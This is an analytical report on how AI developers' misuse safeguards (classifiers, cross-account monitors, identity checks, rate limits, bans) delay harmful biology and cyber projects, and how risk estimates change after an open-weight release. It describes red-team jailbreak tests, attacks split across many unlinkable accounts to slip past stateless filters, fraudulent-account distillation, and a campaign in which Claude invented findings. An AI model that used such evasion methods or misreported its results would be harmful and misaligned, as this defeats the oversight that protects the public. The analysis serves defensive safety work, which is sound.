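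However, the 30 hours cover only the person who succeeded. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours for that one discovery, nearly 60 times as long. Someone who starts without a method can't know whether they will be the one who finds it, so their expected delay is probably much closer to the larger figure. Novices would presumably need longer still. But anyone who gets a working method from someone else avoids nearly all of this time, and a bug bounty can't measure how often that happens.

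The attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 49% under one type of attack and 32.3% under another. A novice who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive wrong answers without noticing. The uplift model treats an answer as equally useful however the user obtained it, so it could underestimate how much protection the classifiers provide. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

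### What current releases rely on

Anthropic offers one model under two sets of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the two models have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has strict classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser classifiers, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it. Anthropic also describes their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the same underlying model.

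With its safeguards off, the new model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, though the test setup left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic doesn't report comparable results for Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired on all the cyber capability tests, and on most interfaces the service then passes a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

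This conclusion is convincing for requests whose purpose is obvious, as it usually is in a capability test. It is less convincing for attackers who hide their purpose, so the tests by outside contractors are more informative:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.
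- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions, meaning questions with both legitimate and harmful applications. It got useful information on two, both dual-use.

Trajectory Labs got some relevant help from Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers requested only things that Anthropic's policy permits and never told the model why they wanted them. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But the sessions show that a classifier can correctly allow each request without detecting the larger project the requests serve.

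A fixed test set doesn't measure how well safeguards resist an attacker who adapts. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's collection of harmful cyber exchanges, yet the company describes jailbreaking its safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic also tests the safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model, learn which ones are blocked, and go back to try another approach. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

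Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, though it isn't certain that the model has reached this level. Anthropic's protections include real-time classifiers, control over who gets exemptions, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. With these protections in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible". This rating depends on Anthropic keeping control of the model.

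The same document shows how the model responds to harmful requests without the production classifiers. The tests covered 16 policy areas and used single requests that didn't try to get past the safeguards. Through the API, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a service gives a model), the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. On claude.ai, with a nearly final version of Anthropic's system prompt, it did so for 99.53%. The failure rate was therefore about 11 times as high without the prompt, so some of what looks like trained refusal comes from instructions that the host adds.

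OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection. Its safety overview says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing the model, and *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probes. The list explains how OpenAI intends to prevent misuse, but measuring how much delay each layer adds requires attack tests.

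Block counts from real use are even harder to interpret. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic then recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with biology blocks down about 40% and cybersecurity blocks down about 60%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That is possible if nearly all the missing blocks had affected harmless requests, but then the number of blocks is a very poor measure of protection.

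Classifiers also have to be switched on to block harmful requests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in which these classifiers didn't cover exchanges with contractors. We can't tell from the number of exchanges whether anyone misused the models. But the gap shows that a developer has to check the classifiers' coverage separately, because a good test result doesn't apply to traffic that bypasses them.

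### Why a block rate doesn't give the harm prevented

A block rate alone is a poor measure of how long a safeguard delays a harmful project. In a hypothetical case, a classifier blocks 95% of attempts and the project needs 90 answers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the user needs about 1,800 attempts. That takes 30 hours at one minute per attempt, or 300 hours at ten minutes.

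But the block rate would also be 95% if the successful 5% all came from one method that works every time. A user who knows this method needs only 90 attempts and loses almost no time, while a user who never discovers it may get no answers.

The block rate also depends on which attempts the developer includes. Adding many crude attacks to the test set would raise the rate without improving the classifier. Sometimes the standard for comparison is another classifier. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. Conversations that both systems miss don't affect that percentage.

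A developer that knows the delay still needs the other inputs of the uplift model to work out the harm prevented. For example, if a model gives a novice no help beyond what they can find online, even a perfect classifier prevents no harm by that novice.

Anthropic said it blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is better evidence of prevented harm than a test with hired attackers, because the users were real. But estimating how much harm Anthropic prevented would require knowing whether the scientists meant to make a weapon, whether they would have succeeded with Claude's help, and whether they could continue without it.

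### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Large biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of safeguards by counting attacks, but the experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also forecast the effect of protective measures. Their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk rose from the 0.3% baseline to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if a set of protective measures was also in place. The measures would thus remove about nine-tenths of the increase, if we simply subtract the medians.

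The drop to 0.4% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* assumes that two groups of measures are both in place. One would require the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks. The other would require companies that make synthetic nucleic acids, such as DNA, to screen their customers and orders. The figure doesn't separate the effects of jailbreak safeguards, closed weights and DNA screening, so it isn't an estimate of what hosted safeguards achieve alone.

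The forecast is also a poor guide to an open-weight release, because the experts were imagining a world where the law forbids publishing the weights of these models. A developer that publishes its weights can't claim the full drop to 0.4%, though DNA screening would still apply to people who use the published model.

The forecasts are uncertain. Most respondents expected that AI wouldn't match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts also had to assume that jailbreak safeguards were in place, so their answers reflect how much they think good safeguards could achieve and don't show how well any existing classifier works.

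It would also take too long to check the forecasts against events. A 1.25% annual risk means one epidemic every 80 years on average, and 0.4% means one every 250 years. A decade without an epidemic would provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

### The wet-lab trial

Researchers can measure whether models help novices with an earlier step, laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models available in summer 2025. Active Site supplied the laboratory materials but gave minimal instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

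Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with language models completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to roughly four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

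Active Site used versions of some relevant models with their biosecurity safeguards removed, so blocked requests are unlikely to be the main reason the models failed to help participants. More likely, models of that generation gave novices little help with these tasks even when they answered. For those models and this kind of user, the pre-mitigation uplift was probably small, so classifiers could have prevented little harm, whatever their block rate.

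The result doesn't show how much the far stronger models of 2026 would help. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, for whom a model might save time on work they already know how to do. Participants in the trial also didn't face obstacles such as obtaining materials or avoiding attention.

Most of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. The survey covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would succeed, about five times the actual figure. The virologists predicted 40%, while the superforecasters came closer with 16%. Experts in the earlier survey had made the opposite mistake about a virology test, underestimating how soon AI would do well on it. High test scores evidently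 don't translate directly into practical help for novices.

Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the results. They estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident as well as a deliberate attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change reflects new evidence about what the models can do for novices, and doesn't measure how much safeguards reduce the risk.

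The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with language models succeed, compared with 5% of those without. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the expected risk, because an outbreak also depends on many things that the trial doesn't measure. If the forecasters are right, a safeguard that cut the success rate by four-fifths would reduce the total risk by much less than four-fifths.

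Active Site compared people who had language models with people who didn't. To measure the effect of safeguards, a trial would also have to compare people using a safeguarded model with people using the same model without safeguards. It would need to be much larger, too. With success rates this low, each group would need roughly 430 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

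## What do account checks, rate limits and bans add when misuse is spread over many queries?

Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1 showed that a classifier can correctly allow every message and still miss a harmful project. Someone planning misuse may need answers to many questions that students, engineers and scientists also ask for good reasons. Developers allow these questions because blocking them all would make the model useless to honest users. The harm comes from how one person uses the combined answers, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect.

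Computer scientists call such a filter stateless. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a defence against this kind of misuse, defines a stateless defence as one whose decision on a request doesn't depend on earlier requests. A stateful defence takes earlier requests into account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that making a stateless filter more accurate doesn't solve the problem, because the missing evidence isn't in the message. Wybitul (2025) notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a filter can only guess a user's purpose from text the user wrote, which may be false.

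Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Russia who had Claude draft requests for price quotes, write tender documents and look up suppliers. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane". But the same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, so anyone who read the messages together could see what the quotes were for.

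### What a developer can learn from an account

A developer that keeps logs can review an account's activity over weeks, as well as judge whether a single message is acceptable. Anthropic summarises an account's conversations and compares the account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as sudden spikes. It also checks its own records against outside information, including industry reports and posts on hacker forums. Human investigators can then follow up on what the automated systems find.

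In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The block had already kept Claude's help from the applicant on that one document, but investigators looked further because the application placed the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm.

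### One account or twenty

An invented example shows how much depends on knowing which messages belong together. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of a misuser's messages, since most of them look ordinary, and staff review any account with three flags. If each message has the same independent chance of a flag, the chance that an account with n messages gets a review is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ − n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.02² × 0.98ⁿ⁻²

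The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. If the misuser sends 200 messages from one account, the monitor raises four flags on average and the chance of a review is about 76%.

Now suppose the same person sends the same 200 messages from 20 accounts, ten from each, and the developer can't tell that the accounts are connected. The monitor still raises four flags on average, but they usually land on different accounts. Each account has less than a 0.1% chance of getting three flags, and the chance that staff review any of the 20 is about 2%. If the developer links the accounts into four groups of five, the chance rises to 28%. If it links all 20, the chance returns to 76%, although the monitor itself hasn't improved.

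The developer could instead require fewer flags before reviewing an account, but then it would review many more innocent people. Suppose a million ordinary users send 200 messages each, the monitor flags 0.1% of those messages, and each review takes 15 minutes.

| Flags needed for a review | Chance of review: one account, 200 messages | Chance of any review: 20 unlinked accounts | Ordinary accounts reviewed | Staff time on ordinary accounts |
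|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 181,000 | 45,000 hours |
| 2 | 91% | 28% | 17,500 | 4,400 hours |
| 3 | 76% | 2% | 1,100 | 280 hours |

With a threshold of one flag, staff would almost certainly review one of the 20 accounts. But they might well close the case, because most of the account's ten messages would look harmless and 181,000 other accounts would look much the same.

Even with a threshold of three flags, most accounts sent for review are false alarms. If there were ten misusers with one account each among the million ordinary users, staff would find seven or eight of them in about 1,140 reviews, or one in every 150. A developer that banned accounts automatically at three flags would mostly ban innocent people, which is why human review matters despite its cost.

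Account linking also has to be accurate. Suppose the developer wrongly treats 20 ordinary users as one person because they share a university network. Together they send 4,000 messages and receive four flags on average, so the group has the same 76% chance of being reviewed as the misuser.

### Detecting related requests across accounts

A developer that can't tell who is behind an account may still notice that several accounts are asking about related things. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to do this. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together to determine whether they are part of an attack.

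The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over many accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding assistants and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
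| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining evidence across accounts clearly helped, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. In one comparison, a monitor that did this caught 85.0% of attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 68.3%. With the combined monitor, 99% of all attacks completed at most 25.4 harmful steps before it caught them or they ended undetected, compared with 37.2 steps with the ordinary monitor.

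But the monitor in these results isn't ready for a company to deploy. If 272 attack conversations are mixed with 27,200 ordinary ones, a 1.47% false-alarm rate means refusing something in about 400 ordinary conversations. Real misuse is presumably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of ordinary traffic grew. Even in an attack that counts as caught, the attacker may have obtained many useful answers before the first refusal. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse.

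They also had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. The attacks exposed two faults. The monitor sometimes put related requests in separate groups, and it kept ambiguous old examples in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same method across accounts.

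Most of this evidence concerns cyber misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) used biology questions as well as cybersecurity ones, and tested a monitor that looked for related harmful requests across independent conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers who split their questions could still often get past it.

Sun and colleagues explain the limit of such monitors by distinguishing the requests a service can link to one user from the requests whose answers reach one person. Someone who collects pieces of information through separate accounts may send the service exactly the same messages as several unconnected people who ask for those pieces legitimately. In that case, no analysis of the messages can tell the two situations apart.

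Suppose that for one essential step of a harmful project, the service receives 11 equivalent requests, ten from ordinary users and one from the misuser. If nothing distinguishes them, the service has to block all 11 to be certain of stopping the project. Blocking at random costs ten ordinary requests for each harmful one. For an attacker who makes only one attempt, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest success rate an ideal defender can guarantee across all tasks is:

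1 − B/D

B is the number of legitimate requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In a collection of 91 programming tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same functions, D was 1,998. If the defender refused to block more than 1% of those legitimate requests (a B of about 114), it could not push the attacker's success on every task below about 94%.

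A service has a much better chance of stopping misuse if ordinary users have long-standing accounts and the misuser arrives through new ones, because it can then be stricter with newcomers with little effect on everyone else. But this advantage disappears if the misuser can keep trying and learn which requests get through. In the experiments, an attacker that learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that used a fixed approach.

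The researchers tested ten policies, ranging from no defence to one with perfect knowledge of which function each request served. To be acceptable, a policy could block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

Sun and colleagues set a harsh test, in which every part of each task was acceptable alone and the attacker could use as many unconnected identities as it wanted. Brown and colleagues got better results because the parts of their simulated attacks resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary traffic. A real biological project could fall anywhere between these cases. Three possible remedies follow directly from Sun and colleagues' proof: linking identities reliably, imposing a real cost on each new identity, or controlling what people do with the answers.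 A hosting company can provide the first two through its account system.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that got past checks on individual messages but not checks on accounts. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored.

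The group's software split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and its operators told Claude they were cybersecurity staff testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans chose targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

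Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

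By then, the group had already broken into a handful of its targets, and Anthropic has evidence that the group passed lasting access to other teams. Banning the accounts couldn't remove that access, but warning the victims gave them a chance to remove it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. A safety case would need that figure, because the longer detection takes, the more help a misuser gets before the first ban.

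### Identity checks

In the invented example, the misuser needs 20 accounts to reduce the chance of a review from 76% to 2%. Opening them takes little effort if each requires only an email address, but is much harder if each requires a different person's government ID. Identity checks (KYC) therefore make the monitor more effective, even though they provide no information about any message. Anthropic can also require a check when it detects signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail.

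Determined organisations can use large networks of fraudulent accounts to get around account checks, rate limits and bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

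Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data about the requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. These are Anthropic's own accusations against competitors, but they match the pattern in the invented example. A typical prompt looked harmless, and its purpose became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

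An ID check can also identify someone other than the person using the model. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Even a valid ID from the reseller would not have identified that customer.

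### Rate limits

A rate limit helps most against misuse that needs many answers quickly. A strict limit would considerably slow a cyberattack that sends several requests per second, but a biological project may need far fewer requests. The novice in the safety case's worked example makes three harmful requests a day, which is fewer than many people make in ordinary use.

Spreading requests over many accounts weakens rate limits too. Anthropic attributes its largest distillation campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic also says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each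 sent fewer than six requests a day, and customers wouldn't accept a limit low enough to stop that.

Campaigns of this size still attract attention because their total volume is enormous. A project that needs 90 answers doesn't produce that volume, so Anthropic's success against distillation is weak evidence that it would notice a small biological project spread over a few accounts. Limits can still slow evasion. If each new identity costs money and allows only a few attempts, a misuser can't test which requests get through as freely as the attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments could.

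### Verified access

A developer can also limit what unverified users may ask. Wybitul proposes a system in which a classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, and the service checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no verification. Questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require confirmation from the user's institution, and the service would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

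Verifying users before answering advanced questions would make it less useful to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. An anonymous user couldn't get answers to advanced virology questions, however harmless each one looked, while a verified virologist could get them without having to get past a filter. But the developer would still have to draw the line between ordinary and advanced questions, and a misuser could ask anything below it. Wybitul presents the idea as a concept and hasn't tested it. He also acknowledges that it would reduce privacy and make access unequal, since a capable researcher without a recognised institution might not qualify.

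Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from two cases in which researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins. Its biology classifier mostly allowed the work because the classifier is meant to block help with known weapons that could be catastrophic, and these projects could also have led to medicines. Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

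However, an institutional email address isn't enough to establish trust. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and in the chikungunya case the institution itself was part of the concern. A programme would have to judge both the institution and the project, then keep monitoring how people use their access. It would also attract impostors. Anthropic found that people creating fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has since strengthened the checks on all three.

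### Bans and reports

A ban stops further requests from an account, but the user keeps the answers already received. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. It had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

Bans may not keep people out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further through subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

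These were experienced organisations, and a novice working alone might need much longer to return. But their speed matters for safety cases that count the delay from bans. In the worked example, bans added one month to every two months of work. If someone needs four days to replace an account, the developer would have to ban that person seven or eight times in those two months to cause that much delay.

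Reporting misuse to the authorities can achieve more than a ban, because police or intelligence services can act against a person who has moved to another service. The developer can also warn victims and other AI companies, as Anthropic did in several of these cases. The developer can do this only if it has noticed the misuse and has some idea who was responsible.

### What the developer no longer finds out

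When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer receives no messages to flag and has no accounts to link. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to another model that ran on an internal network. Anthropic could study the user's conversations with Claude, notice that the default scenario had changed to targets in Taiwan, and ban the accounts. The other model's developer would have had no comparable record of what happened on that network.

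Account monitoring, like classifiers, protects only the traffic it covers, and hosting a model doesn't guarantee a record of its use. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the service doesn't store their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide content, and its customers continued to reach Claude through similar services after the bans. Anthropic now considers data retention one of the requirements for offering advanced biology capabilities safely.

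Where records exist, they can reveal activity that governments don't know about. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Records of past misuse also improve detection. After studying 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. The developer of an open-weight model would have to learn about such users from victims, researchers or the police.

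Account checks may also deter people who fear that a company will identify and report them. Nobody knows how many, since people who never try don't appear in the logs, and the users in Anthropic's cases tried despite the risk. The uplift model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. If checks discourage some people, the model understates the benefit of hosting, and an open-weight release could lead to more attempts as well as more successes.

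A developer can also use logs to correct its risk estimate. Logs can show how many people seem to be attempting a particular kind of misuse, how many questions they ask and how long they persist, all of which are inputs to the uplift model. These figures are incomplete even for a hosted model, because some misusers go undetected, and the developer can't collect them at all for downloaded copies.

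## How should risk be re-estimated once the weights are public?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still use the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues but has to re-examine nearly every input. The largest change is in E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards.

### What changes in the formula

Refusal training is the only obstacle left for someone who downloads the weights, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts the cost of removing it at a few hundred dollars of computing.

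Sometimes a released model has few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

If E(r) is zero, the equation that links the two success curves becomes:

p_post(r/Q) = p_pre(r/Q)

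Once the weights are public, the post-mitigation curve is the same as the pre-mitigation curve, so the risk-reduction credit is zero. The request rate Q could reverse the decision for the hosted model, but it no longer affects the result because it only determined how much delay the safeguards caused.

A developer might still want some credit for refusal training. In the invented example, if refusal training delayed every actor by a full week, the yearly risk would fall from 1.0 to about 0.90. Most people would be delayed less, because others publish copies without refusals. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face.

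| Input | Effect of release | Basis for the new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E(r), evasion time | Falls to about zero | Tests of safeguard removal, and modified copies already online |
| Q, requests per unit of time | Stops affecting the result | Follows from the formula |
| p_none, success with no model | Stays the same | The original expert judgement |
| p_pre, success with a model that answers everything | May rise through further training and added tools, or fall for people who can't run the model | Capability tests, then judgement about what they mean for a real project |
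| a, attempts per year | May rise | Mostly judgement |
| T, time invested | May shift towards more persistent actors | Judgement |
| D, damage per success | May rise with better help or fall with better defences | Judgement |

### The claims that fail

Two claims of the safety case fail outright. C3, that the safeguards will stay in place, fails because anyone can remove them. C2.1, that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, fails because nobody can roll back every copy of a released model or ensure that every copy receives safety updates (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

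Even C1, the claim that only one route to harm could push the risk above the threshold, needs new support. The developer based it on tests of the model it planned to serve, and further training after release might make that model useful for a second route.

Releasing the weights resembles the universal jailbreak in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, except that the developer could not withdraw the model or respond in any other way. As in the simulation, the risk would take time to reach its new level, and companies that screen DNA orders could use that time to prepare.

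The simulation also keeps the number of attempts fixed and gives users no more help than the pre-mitigation model would, but releasing the weights may increase both.

### Why the pre-mitigation estimate may be too low

Developers usually estimate pre-mitigation risk by testing a helpful-only model, but people who download the weights can also train the model on specialised material and connect it to software the developer never tested it with. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors point out that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on its worst possible behaviour, and can't fully evaluate the realistic risks of open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, or further training for a harmful purpose.

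*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compares safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap between the two versions in dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities grew with model size. A developer that judged a release by the safeguarded version would therefore underestimate the risk more for a larger model. This is good evidence for removing the credit given to safeguards. It doesn't show how much more capable a modified model can be than the helpful-only version. A developer has to find that out by fine-tuning its own model.

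The number of attempts may also rise, because nobody monitors how the model is used. Casper says that people who produce sexual abuse images of children favour open models, which run offline on their own devices with little opportunity for moderation. But this doesn't show how many of them would not have tried without an open model, and people who want to make a biological weapon may behave differently. Any estimate of additional attempts is therefore mostly judgement.

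An assessment of a release also has to include the trained scientists and government weapons programmes that the safety case leaves out, since they get the same weights and can use them in secret. They may gain proportionally less from a model, but they start with a much higher chance of success. If five trained people a year make an attempt, and the model raises their chance from 6% to 10%, the uplift is 0.2, almost as much as the 0.215 from all 100 novice attempts when the company hosts the model. These numbers are also invented, and there is little evidence for better ones.

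There is much better evidence that modified copies reach people who couldn't have made them. *MAIAM* adds that nobody has to evaluate these copies before using them, so the difference between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation. Casper and colleagues say that hosting platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for tampering would take a lot of computing power.

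A developer shouldn't add a separate allowance for copies that merely lack refusals, because setting E(r) to zero already covers them. The success curve should account for copies that someone has trained to give better help with a harmful project.

The last upward correction is for time, since a released model stays available as long as anyone keeps a copy. Assessors have to judge whether old weights become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them, or less dangerous as defences improve.

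### Why it may be too high

The pre-mitigation estimate assumes that anyone can use the model as easily as an app. But someone who downloads a very large model needs either expensive hardware and the skill to run it, or a service that will run it for them. Developers can measure the hardware requirement, but they can only guess how many would-be misusers it would stop. The requirement also tends to fall, because people publish compressed versions that run on cheaper machines.

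Defenders can also use the weights. Clymer and colleagues explain that measures to make society more resilient don't affect evasion time, but would lower the damage per success or the chance of success in the uplift model. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before anyone exploits them. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems. They expect this to lower the net risk only if defences improve and spread faster than the models' capabilities and attackers' access to the models grow.

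The evidence on this is weak. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term, and notes that an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders have to guard against them all. Many defenders could also use a hosted version of the same model, so only the additional benefit of having the weights should count in favour of release over hosting.

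### The invented example after release

Without safeguards, the yearly risk in the invented example is 1.0. Suppose further training and added tools make every success chance 1.2 times as high, and the lack of monitoring leads to 10% more attempts. The risk after release is:

1.0 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32

The risk with no model is still 0.13, so the uplift is 1.19, compared with 0.215 for the hosted model and the developer's limit of 0.3. Losing the safeguards accounts for 0.655 of the 0.975 increase, or about two-thirds. The rest comes from the two multipliers, which are invented, like the other numbers in the example. In this case, a developer that only removed the credit for safeguards would get an uplift of 0.87, which is still above the limit, and would reach the right decision.

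The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Starting with the third row, each row changes one thing about the released model in the second row. People who can't run the model have the same chance of success as they would with no model.

| Situation | Risk per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit removed, no other correction | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Released model: success chances × 1.2, attempts × 1.1 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
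| Success chances × 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
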